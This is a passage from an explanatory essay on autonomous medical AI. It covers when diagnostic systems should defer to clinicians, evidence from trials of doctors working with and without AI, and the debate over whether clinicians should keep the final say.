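Patients seem more likely to attend a referral appointment when they get their result immediately. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a trial in Rwanda with 275 patients whose AI result called for referral. Of those who heard immediately, 51.5% went to the appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human to grade the images. Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*,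 combined this trial with five other studies and also found better attendance with AI. Their average is hard to apply to any one clinic because it mixes autonomous systems with ones that assist a human grader, and attendance at screening with attendance at later specialist appointments.

Follow-up after this kind of screening ranges from 30% to 75%, according to *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination*. Few clinics have adopted the AI exam. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis of US patients with diabetes from 2019 to 2023, in which fewer than 5% had AI screening.

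### Systems that go further

UpDoc is software that adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that UpDoc's maker describes it as the first cleared medical software in which patients deal directly with a large language model. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood-sugar targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings by voice or text, and the software applies the clinician's rule.

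Vara, a German company, announced in September 2026 that its breast-screening software had European certification to report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist.

Utah has waived its prescribing laws for several pilot programmes. Doctronic's chatbot renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written, within limits described in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Nolla's app has written first-time acne prescriptions since October 2026 (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, 2026). Two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's experiment (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026).

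| System | What it may decide | When it must stop or involve a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| UpDoc | The next insulin dose | At the clinician's maximum dose; it follows the clinician's safety plan if blood sugar is too high or low |
| Vara | That a mammogram is clearly normal | For every other mammogram, and for all of a site's mammograms if monitoring signals leave set limits |
| Doctronic | Renewals of 190 common drugs, excluding pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injections | For uncertain requests, and for the first 250 renewals in each class of drug |
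| Nolla | Which of eight acne creams and gels to prescribe | For the first 100 patients; after that, doctors review prescriptions only once they have gone out |

With UpDoc, the clinician and patient can choose a blood-sugar target that reflects the patient's values before the software calculates anything. A lower target protects the eyes and kidneys over many years but makes dangerously low blood sugar more likely, so someone who lives alone or drives for a living may want a higher one. There is less evidence for the product itself. The FDA summary lists no clinical studies, since the clearance relied on UpDoc's similarity to an older dosing program. However, Digital Health Insights describes a 2023 trial in which patients using the technology reached the right dose sooner and controlled their blood sugar better than patients with standard care.

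The only mistake Vara's software can make on its own is to miss a cancer. The women being screened don't set the threshold for calling a scan "clearly normal", and few women in the RSNA survey were comfortable with AI reading their scans alone. Vara cites its study of 461,818 women as evidence, but radiologists still read the mammograms in that study, and the announcement gives no rate of missed cancers for the autonomous mode. Vara's plan for stopping autonomous reading is more impressive because it monitors each site as well as each scan, so it could catch a fault that starts when a hospital buys a new machine.

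Utah's pilots reduce human review in stages, but the early stages cover few cases. Even if doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%. If they found none in Nolla's first 100 patients, it could be as high as 3%. A 3% error rate may be acceptable for creams whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, but 1.2% could be far too high for a drug with dangerous interactions. Doctronic told regulators that its system agreed with physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, but that figure doesn't measure how well the system spots the rare patient who should stop taking a drug, which is the hard part of a renewal.

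Doctronic was also less autonomous in practice than its launch suggested. Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July, according to AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In March, eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board had asked the state to halt the programme. Utah kept it but removed two drugs from the list.

### When should a system ask for help?

All of these systems hand some cases to a clinician, which is known as deferral. Decision theory gives a rule for when to do it. A system should decide alone if

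expected loss from its answer < expected loss from the clinician's answer + cost of asking

Suppose a system reads mammograms and either recalls a woman for more tests or doesn't. A needless recall counts as a loss of 1, a missed cancer as 20, and asking a radiologist as 0.1. When radiologists read these scans, they miss 30% of cancers and needlessly recall 10% of healthy women. For a scan with a 2% probability of cancer, the system's better answer is not to recall:

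System: 0.02 × 20 = 0.40

Radiologist: 0.02 × 0.30 × 20 + 0.98 × 0.10 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.32

The system should therefore ask. Repeating the calculation for other probabilities, costs and values gives these ranges:

| Loss from a missed cancer | Cost of asking | System should ask between |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 1.4% and 11.6% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 3.5% and 7.2% |
| 20 | 0.6 | never |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.6% and 33% |

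In the first row, a system that puts the probability of cancer at 50% is about as unsure of the diagnosis as it can be, but it should still recall the woman without asking anyone. It should ask a radiologist only if the radiologist's answer would be enough better than the system's to justify getting it.

The last row is for a woman who minds a missed cancer less, relative to a needless recall, than the woman in the first row does. At a 3% probability of cancer, the system should report her scan as normal without asking a clinician, but it should ask about the first woman's scan. Allowing the system to defer therefore doesn't avoid the question of whose utilities to use.

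### CoDoC

A Google team built CoDoC, published in 2023, to learn such a rule from past cases. For each case, it needed the diagnostic AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion, and whether the disease was present (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). It then estimated whether the AI or the clinician was more likely to be right at each score. Typically, it accepted the AI's answer when the score was very low or very high and deferred to the clinician in between. Its developers also had to choose a number to weigh missed disease against false alarms.

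Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women. In Britain two people read each mammogram, with a third opinion if necessary. If the AI had deferred to that process only when CoDoC required it, screening would have found as many cancers, with recalls falling from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The headline claim was 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the preprint (96.1% without CoDoC and 96.9% with it) imply a reduction of about a fifth.

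The team also tested CoDoC with five commercial programs that use chest X-rays to decide who needs a laboratory test for tuberculosis. On data from screening centres in Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of them, raising specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points. It didn't help the other two, which were already much better than the radiologists. To check whether a better rule would have helped, the researchers let the system learn from the same cases they tested it on, and it still gained almost nothing. This result applies only to rules that rely on the program's confidence score. A rule that also used the patient's history, for instance, might identify X-rays that a radiologist would read better.

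### What clinicians do when the system withholds its answer

CoDoC's gains were estimated from historical records, on the assumption that radiologists would read deferred scans as well as they did when no software was involved. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 hospital clinicians.

Each clinician read nine cases of sudden breathing failure, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were contributing, and chose treatments. They worked without AI on the first three cases. On the other six, some clinicians saw all of a model's predictions, while the rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions the researchers knew to be mostly wrong. The table covers only the diagnoses on which the model did badly.

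| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Missed when present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnosed when absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |

Withholding the bad predictions prevented most of the harm to accuracy, but clinicians then tended to miss more disease. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, which could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose by a statistically significant 35% in relative terms. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a hint that the disease was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have paid more attention to the diseases for which the screen still showed a prediction.

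Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so practice or fatigue could explain part of the difference. The researchers also chose by hand which predictions to hide, and a real system would choose wrongly more often.

A deferral rule should therefore use the error rates clinicians have when they know the system has deferred. If that knowledge raised the share of cancers that radiologists miss from 30% to 35% in the mammogram example, the range of cancer probabilities in which the system should ask a radiologist would shrink from 1.4–11.6% to 1.5–10.1%. At a probability of 11%, the system should then recall the woman without asking, although it would ask under a rule based on old records.

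### Systems that admit ignorance

MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* describes a 2026 design by Sebastián Cajas Ordoñez, Leo Anthony Celi and colleagues. One module checks whether the evidence and the complexity of the case justify a model's confidence. If they don't, the system pauses and requests a particular test or more of the patient's history, or recommends a specialist. The team is working to implement this at Beth Israel Lahey Health.

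Celi also wrote "Can AI Say 'I Don't Know'?" with Sikora and Abdulnour for the *New England Journal of Medicine* in May 2026. According to CancerConnect's summary, *When AI Can't Say "I Don't Know"*, they propose that a medical AI should point out missing or conflicting information, admit when a question is outside its field, offer several options when no single answer is clear, and ask for human review when it isn't confident. They also suggest that hospitals could track how often a system expresses doubt and compare this with how often it is right.

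Such tracking would be valuable, since neither proposal includes results from patients. It would also reveal a system that avoids errors by marking every case as uncertain. But low confidence alone is a poor reason to defer to a clinician. The two best tuberculosis programs surely had low confidence on some X-rays, and sending those to the radiologists would not have improved the results.

According to CancerConnect, AI should perhaps be especially ready to say it isn't sure about very serious decisions, such as choosing a cancer treatment. That makes sense for cancer, where there is usually time to ask, but not for suspected meningitis, where there isn't.

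### What would justify deciding alone?

The retinopathy system has two advantages that matter at least as much as its accuracy. Nearly everyone with a given result would want the same next step, and there is usually another check before a mistake does lasting harm. A specialist can catch a false alarm before treatment, and next year's photographs may show disease the system missed. Neither advantage applies to patients A and B at a 15% probability of Hodgkin's disease. They want opposite things, and chemotherapy can't be undone. Deferring to a clinician would help them only if the clinician asked what they wanted.

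A system also needs limits it can detect itself, such as a photograph too blurred to use or a maximum dose, and someone has to be available when it reaches one. The nine young people who never saw an eye specialist benefited little from a prompt, autonomous result.

How good a system has to be also depends on what patients would get without it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people with diabetes have retinopathy that calls for referral. If all 1,000 have the AI exam, it flags 174 of the 200, and if 64% of those go to a specialist, 112 see one. If the clinic instead refers everyone and 22% go, as in the trial of young people, 44 of the 200 see one. Direct referral would reach more people with the disease than the AI exam if over 56% of patients went. *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination* reports that 66% of American adults with diabetes have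 an eye exam each year.

Specialists miss cases too. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33% to 73% of cases. Even if they found 73%, more than 76% of referred patients would have to attend for direct referral to find more disease than the AI exam. The accuracy figures come from adults and the attendance figures from young people, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But the calculation suggests offering the AI exam first to people who have missed their appointments, who would otherwise have no exam.

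A shortage of clinicians can therefore justify autonomy that would be a mistake elsewhere. In the mammogram example, if the cost of asking rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the system should never ask. But hospitals and companies partly control that cost. A hospital that dismisses half its radiologists makes questions to the rest slower and more expensive, which makes the rule more likely to leave the decision to the software, even though the software is no better. A fair comparison assumes the number of clinicians that a health service could reasonably provide, which may be more than it employs.

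## Does giving a clinician the final say improve decisions?

Most medical AI makes a suggestion that a clinician can accept or overrule, and doctors' organisations want to keep it that way. The American Medical Association (AMA) calls the technology "augmented intelligence" to stress that it should assist doctors. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, says physicians "have to be in the loop" (Axios, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

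A clinician with the final say can correct the software's mistakes but can also overrule its correct answers. Whether this improves decisions overall depends on how often each happens and how much it affects the patient.

### The argument for leaving the doctor out

Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla think doctors will soon make AI's decisions worse. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), they predict that AI alone will outperform doctors, including those who use AI, and will be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030.

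The prediction covers five tasks: questioning patients, drawing up a differential diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. Surgery and other physical procedures would still need people. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the prediction also excludes radiology, because AI alone hasn't reliably beaten doctors there.

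Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models already match or outperform doctors at the five tasks.
2. The gap will grow, because models keep improving while doctors who rely on them lose skill.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, it is also better than the two together.
4. Requiring a doctor's approval will therefore make care worse.

The claim to test is that patients do best with both a doctor and a model. This could be true even if the model is better than doctors on average, because it might still make some mistakes that most doctors would catch.

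Two of the authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online clinic, and his father Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). Curai would presumably be cheaper to run without the doctors who supervise its AI assistants, an arrangement Vinod Khosla and Emanuel disclose in a follow-up essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*.

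These interests are a good reason to check how the authors chose their evidence. They dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet they rely on other results from GPT-4, which is also out of date. This is only partly inconsistent, because a newer model will probably beat doctors if an older one did, but may do well even if an older one did badly. A more serious problem is that nearly all their evidence comes from written cases and simulated patients.

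### How good does the reviewer have to be?

Emanuel explains the claim about teams in an interview with Southwick (2026), *Ezekiel Emanuel*. He says that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce a mistake than to fix one.

Whether giving the doctor the final say improves accuracy depends on three rates. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the doctor corrects, and *w* the share of its right answers that the doctor replaces with wrong ones.

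Accuracy with a doctor's review = *a* × (1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Review improves accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes:

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *w*

If the AI is right 90% of the time, giving a doctor the final say improves accuracy only if the doctor is more than 9 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, the doctor must be more than 999 times as likely, which is possible only if the doctor almost never intervenes.

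Suppose an AI is right for 900 of 1,000 patients. A doctor reviewing its answers corrects half of the 100 wrong ones but also changes 6% of the 900 right ones to wrong ones. That fixes 50 errors but adds 54, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.6%.

But patients might still be better off. Suppose each of the 50 corrections catches a cancer the AI missed, with a loss of 20 as in the earlier mammogram example, and each of the 54 new mistakes leads to a needless test, with a loss of 1. Review then prevents a loss of 1,000 and causes a loss of 54. If the doctor instead tended to dismiss the AI's true warnings and correct its false alarms, review could do serious harm at the same accuracy. Emanuel's argument is based on how many answers are right, so it settles the question only when all mistakes are about equally bad.

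### Doctors with a chatbot

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use ordinary resources such as Google, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis, and sensible next steps.

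In the JAMA study, physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. On its face, this result reflects badly on the physicians, who gained almost nothing from a tool that could have raised their scores by 16 points or more.

However, the 92% comes from only 18 answers, three for each case. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave the model, while the physicians wrote their own, and 14 of the 50 physicians had used such a model at most once before. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial didn't test why the physicians gained so little. Some may have rejected good advice, and others may have received none because they asked the wrong question.

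A later trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), suggests that much of the problem was how doctors used the model. It used the same six cases and a version of GPT-4 with new instructions. The trial randomly assigned 70 doctors to see the model's analysis either before or after giving their own. The model then set out where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis.

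| | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh: ordinary chatbot (median) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett: doctor answers first (mean) | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett: AI answers first (mean) | 75% | 85% | 87% |

This time, doctors scored 7 to 10 points higher with the model. The difference between seeing the AI's answer first and seeing it second was small enough to be chance, as was the gap between either group and AI alone. But doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test closest to a real decision.

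Some of the gain may have nothing to do with AI. The 75% is what doctors in the "doctor first" group scored before they saw the model's analysis. They could then revise their answers, and reconsidering a hard case might help even without the model's input. The researchers also scored only 30 answers from AI alone, so they could easily have missed a real difference of a few points.

The trial is evidence against the strongest form of the JAMA claim, since a better interface nearly closed the gap between doctors with AI and AI alone. But it doesn't show that the doctors added anything, because neither group scored higher than the model alone.

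The results are similar for decisions about what to do next. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 physicians five cases about treatment and follow-up. Physicians with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it, and close to GPT-4 alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case than those without it. Experts had agreed in advance which answers deserved points, so a high score meant that a physician's choices matched the experts'.

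### Emergency notes and X-rays

Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes a 2026 study in *Science* in which Peter Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1-preview model the notes staff had written when 76 patients arrived at a Boston emergency department. The model named the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 67% of cases. Two experienced doctors who read the cases did so in 55% and 50%.

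Bias among the graders is unlikely to explain the gap, because they could rarely tell which lists of diagnoses came from the AI. But 12 percentage points of 76 patients is only about nine people. The doctors compared with the AI were also working from notes, and couldn't examine the patient or ask questions as they would in an emergency department. The AI and the doctors worked separately, so the comparison supports the claim that AI can be more accurate, but it doesn't show whether a doctor's review of the AI's diagnosis would help or hurt. The most likely diagnosis on arrival may also not be the most important one, as with the chest-pain patient in the opening example.

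Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues ran an experiment, first published in 2023, to find out why teams of clinicians and AI fall short. About 180 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than roughly two-thirds of them. Seeing the history improved their assessments, but seeing the AI's predictions did not, on average.

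Agarwal's team concluded that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion and treated it as independent evidence, even though they and the AI were looking at the same X-ray. If a shadow looks like pneumonia to both of them, the AI's agreement is weaker evidence than a blood test that points to pneumonia, because the shadow could have misled them both. The researchers thought that, unless radiologists could learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone.

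A much larger trial of breast screening had a better result. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read by radiologists with AI support, or by two radiologists in the usual way. Sánchez reports these results:

| | With AI support | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
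| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' screen-reading workload also fell by 44%. The trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths, so some of the extra cancers found may have been harmless. The higher sensitivity doesn't rule this out, because finding harmless cancers at screening also raises sensitivity. Fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI group, which would be expected if some of the extra cancers were harmful, but that difference could be due to chance.

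MASAI is the best evidence here that doctors and AI can work well together, because it involved real women and followed them after the scan. It had no group in which AI read every mammogram alone, so AI alone might have done better still. The trial also doesn't contradict Emanuel and his co-authors, who make an exception for radiology. Their claim is about tasks like taking a history and drawing up a differential diagnosis, for which there is no trial of this size.

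### What the pooled studies show

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, at least 20 of them medical. They compared each team with whichever partner did better alone. Teams did better than people alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

This finding is the main support for the JAMA paper's claim about teams, and it is real evidence because the pattern held across many kinds of task. But an average over past experiments can't show that the loss is unavoidable. Doctors working with AI got very different results in the two trials on Goh's cases, even though both trials used much the same model. Experiments also usually have the person review every answer, whereas a hospital could ask for review only when it is likely to help.

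According to Hindustan Times, an analysis of 52 clinical studies found that doctors with AI did seven percentage points better than doctors alone, but fewer than half of the doctor-AI teams beat both the doctor and the AI working separately, and some did worse. The analysis concluded, as quoted in Medical Economics, that teams did not outperform AI alone.

There is evidence that AI helps doctors, so a doctor who currently works without it should probably use it. People who defend giving doctors the final say often cite this evidence, but it doesn't answer Emanuel's argument because it doesn't show whether a hospital with a highly accurate AI should have a doctor approve everything it recommends.

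### Why doctors and AI don't simply add up

Doctors sometimes ignore good advice. Medical Economics reports that algorithm aversion, a distrust of computers' recommendations, appears in about 75% of studies on the subject and is strongest among experts. Dan Zeltzer and colleagues studied 461 online urgent-care visits in which an AI questioned the patient by chat and sent its recommendations to a doctor, who made the decision. Physicians who reviewed the visits preferred the AI's recommendation in 21% of them, preferred the doctor's decision in 11%, and rated the two equally in the rest.

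That comes close to directly measuring how often the final say hurts and how often it helps. But the reviewers knew which recommendation came from the AI, and nobody recorded whether the doctors had looked at it before deciding. Some of the 21% may be cases where the doctor never opened the AI's advice, rather than cases where the doctor rejected it. The AI also made recommendations only when its confidence was high enough, so the harder visits were missing.

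Doctors also accept bad advice. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a study in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and access to an AI. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the AI's six suggestions. In one of those three cases, the patient's drooping eyelids and blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle disease. The AI suggested ALS, which is fatal, and cited an electrical muscle test that wasn't in the case.

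The physicians who could see the flawed suggestions scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those whose AI was always right. If the flawed suggestions lowered scores only on the three cases where they appeared, scores on those cases fell by about 23 points. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers, so training alone isn't enough to prevent these errors. The experiment can't show how often this happens in practice, because few hospitals would keep using an AI that was wrong half the time. If an AI is wrong only once in a hundred cases, its errors might be even harder to catch, since a doctor who has agreed with it 99 times has little reason to check the next answer carefully.

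The same doctor can ignore good advice and accept bad advice. In the earlier arithmetic, the first mistake raises *w* and the second lowers *c*. Urging doctors to trust the AI more may reduce the first problem but worsen the second. Doctors need a way to tell good advice from bad, such as a calibrated probability or evidence they can check.

Whoever answers first can influence the other, an effect psychologists call anchoring, and this happens to AI as well as to people. Everett and colleagues looked at 58 cases from their trial, half from each group. When the model had seen the doctor's three diagnoses, its own list included all three in 48% of cases, even though it had instructions to ignore them. When the model answered first, the two lists shared all three diagnoses in only 3% of cases. A doctor who shares their diagnoses before asking for the model's opinion may therefore get back their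 own opinion and mistake it for independent support.

Having the doctor and the AI each answer before seeing the other's answer would show where they really disagree, but it may not make the doctor's final decision more accurate. Bihorac describes an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI became less and less reliable. Recording their own judgment first didn't improve the physicians' overall accuracy.

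Finally, doctors may lose the skill they need to review the AI's work well. Before one group of doctors started using AI in colonoscopies, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, in 28.4% of patients. After they had got used to AI, they found adenomas in 22.4% of patients when working without it. The study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. In a separate randomised trial, AI support raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8% of patients. Doctors might therefore find more adenomas with AI even if they have become worse at finding them without it, as long as the AI is working.

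Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power failure or cyberattack takes their computers offline. But if routine use of AI erodes doctors' skills, it will be hard to keep such doctors in reserve, whoever normally has the final say. Doctors get much less practice from approving an AI's diagnoses than from making their own.

How people use AI probably matters too. In a Chinese experiment that Bihorac describes, medical students practised with an AI that either answered their questions or only asked them to explain their reasoning. A week after losing access to it, 24.6% of the students who had started with the reasoning prompts solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could get answers and 9% of those who had practised without AI. One case is a very limited test. Still, the students who could get answers did no worse than those who had practised without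 AI, which we wouldn't expect if using AI simply eroded skill.

### Wachter and the doormen

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, had argued in his book *A Giant Leap* that the best care would come from doctors using AI, while AI alone would be medicine's "economy class". The JAMA essay names him as someone its authors disagree with, and he replied in an August 2026 post called "On Straw Men and Doormen".

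He conceded that AI will often outperform doctors at diagnosis and management when someone gives it a curated set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes hinder it. But real patients don't arrive with curated facts. They often don't know which symptoms matter, so a doctor has to find out by asking.

Wachter supported this with an Oxford study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, in which about 1,300 members of the public read descriptions of medical problems and asked a language model for help. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly, but the people who consulted them named one less than 35% of the time.

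In a September reply that appears in Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler point out that Bean's participants were describing someone else's illness. One participant was given a case description that mentioned the worst headache of the patient's life, a warning sign of bleeding in the brain, but told the AI about a "bad headache". They argue that someone who really had that headache would have told the AI it was the worst of their life.

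That criticism of the study is fair but limited. A person in severe pain will probably mention how bad it is, but may not think to mention that they stopped taking a blood thinner last week. They won't learn from first-hand experience that this is relevant, so the AI has to ask.

There is some evidence that an AI can question patients well. Google's AMIE, a language model for medical conversations, questioned actors playing patients in 159 consultations. Specialists rated it favourably on drawing out the main complaint in 97% of them, compared with 50% for physicians. But the physicians had to type their questions in a chat window, an unfamiliar way for most of them to take a history. Emanuel and Baker-Butler rely more on Zeltzer's urgent-care visits, where the AI got its facts from real patients. Those visits show that an AI can question patients well enough to give good advice about common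 complaints such as a urinary infection, but not that it could do so for a confused 80-year-old in an emergency department.

Wachter now mostly agrees with them about this. In his introduction to their response, he says he expects AI to learn eventually to make sense of messy real cases. He still objects that doctors do much more than diagnose and choose treatments, and that patients will continue to value that other work.

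A doctor who seems only to supply diagnoses might do other things that patients would miss, such as breaking bad news well. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* gives the example of doormen, whom people once expected automatic doors to put out of work. But doormen also collected parcels, fed residents' pets and listened to their complaints, and expensive buildings still employ them.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping doormen doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors in the United States misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. They compare doctors who use AI to drivers of cars with automatic safety features, and cite an estimate that such cars kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless ones would.

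Neither side's argument directly addresses who should have the final say. If doctors are valuable because they comfort patients and explain what is happening, a hospital could keep them for that without letting them overrule the AI's diagnosis. The other side cites the number of mistakes doctors make. We can use that to estimate how much a better diagnostician could help, but not how many of the AI's mistakes a doctor would catch.

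The cardiologist Eric Topol made a simpler objection to the JAMA essay: its claim remains unproven in real-world medicine. Emanuel largely agrees. He says that few studies have taken place in real clinics, and blames this on a lack of rules covering regulation, liability and payment for AI that works without a doctor. The models in these studies are also all well behind the current ones, so new trials would have to test newer systems on real patients.

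### Do better diagnoses make patients better?

In a trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, AI gave advice to clinicians, who kept the final say. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* reports that the advice improved how well clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure, the main outcome. Ranji, a hospital physician, compares this to decades of efforts to improve the quality of care, in which hospitals often got better at whatever they were measuring without patients getting healthier.

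The trial didn't test AI working alone, so it neither confirms nor refutes the JAMA prediction. A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't prove that the AI had no effect, since most primary care patients recover whatever the diagnosis and some get worse despite a correct one.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 get a wrong diagnosis. Treatment fails for 40 of the 1,000, and wrong diagnoses cause 10 of those failures. If AI prevents a fifth of the wrong diagnoses, it prevents 2 of the 40 failures, and the failure rate falls from 4.0% to 3.8%. A trial would need nearly 150,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. So a substantial improvement in diagnosis can have only a small effect on patients' health. For a very common condition, preventing even 2 failures in 1,000 would be worthwhile if the advice was cheap and didn't cause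 harm of its own.

The same reasoning applies to the higher scores in the written cases. Goh and colleagues chose cases that were hard but not extremely rare, because easy ones wouldn't have distinguished good reasoning from bad. In an ordinary clinic, many diagnoses are easy for both doctors and AI, so a 16-point lead on hard cases could shrink to very little.

### What a diagnostic score misses

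NDTV's *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems* (2026), an article by a doctor who studies how doctors make treatment decisions, describes two imaginary 68-year-old men whose biopsies show the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Both can either have treatment now or monitor the cancer. An AI can get a perfect score for diagnosing both men correctly without detecting that one would hate living with an untreated cancer and the other would hate being incontinent.

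None of the trials comparing doctors with AI could have detected this. Goh's diagnostic test gave up to 19 points per case, with 15 for plausible diagnoses and the evidence about them, and 4 for the final diagnosis and next steps. It gave no points for finding out what the patient wanted, and nobody could have asked, because the cases were written descriptions. GPT-4's score of 92% is strong evidence that it reasoned well about what was wrong with those patients, but little evidence about which treatment each of them should have had, except where every patient would have wanted the same one.

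A scoring system like this can even count a good decision as a mistake. In the earlier imaginary clinic, every patient has a 15% probability of Hodgkin's disease, 80% of them have patient A's values and 20% have patient B's. Suppose that an AI recommends treatment for everyone, which is the best single rule, and a doctor has the final say:

| What the doctor does | Average gain per patient | Agreement with "treat" |
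|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 0.020 | 100% |
| Overrules it for a random fifth of patients | 0.016 | 80% |
| Asks each patient, and overrules it for those like B | 0.050 | 80% |

An examiner who marks "treat" as the correct answer would give the last two doctors the same score, even though one made the AI's decisions worse, as Emanuel predicts, and the other more than doubled their value.

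A framework that the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published in August 2026 says that physicians remain responsible for decisions that reflect each patient's preferences and goals. The AMA seems to expect its members to act like the doctor who asks patients what they prefer. But many doctors don't ask, as the earlier chemotherapy study found, and those who guess often guess wrong. In the imaginary clinic, a doctor whose guesses were no better than a coin toss would achieve an average gain of only 0.010, half the gain from following the AI.

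The JAMA paper compares medicine with chess, where computers playing alone had overtaken even the best teams of people and computers by 2017. But the goal in chess is already known, while patients have to be asked what they want. If a program asked them and used the answers well, it too could achieve the gain of 0.050, and a doctor who then overruled it without talking to the patient would probably do harm. The importance of preferences therefore justifies having someone ask patients what they want and letting the answers change the decision, but it doesn't by itself justify giving doctors the final say.

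That conversation could happen before the AI makes its recommendation, as when a doctor and patient agree on a blood-sugar target before software adjusts the insulin. In the 2023 insulin trial, patients whose doses were adjusted by AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients whose doctors adjusted them. Requiring a doctor to approve every dose change would probably have slowed the AI group.

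## Who should own the final decision?

If software adjusts a patient's insulin and a dose causes harm, the patient can reasonably ask the doctor, the clinic and the manufacturer to explain what went wrong, even though none of them chose that dose. So a good reason for letting someone make a decision may be a poor reason for holding them accountable for it, and vice versa.

### The clinician

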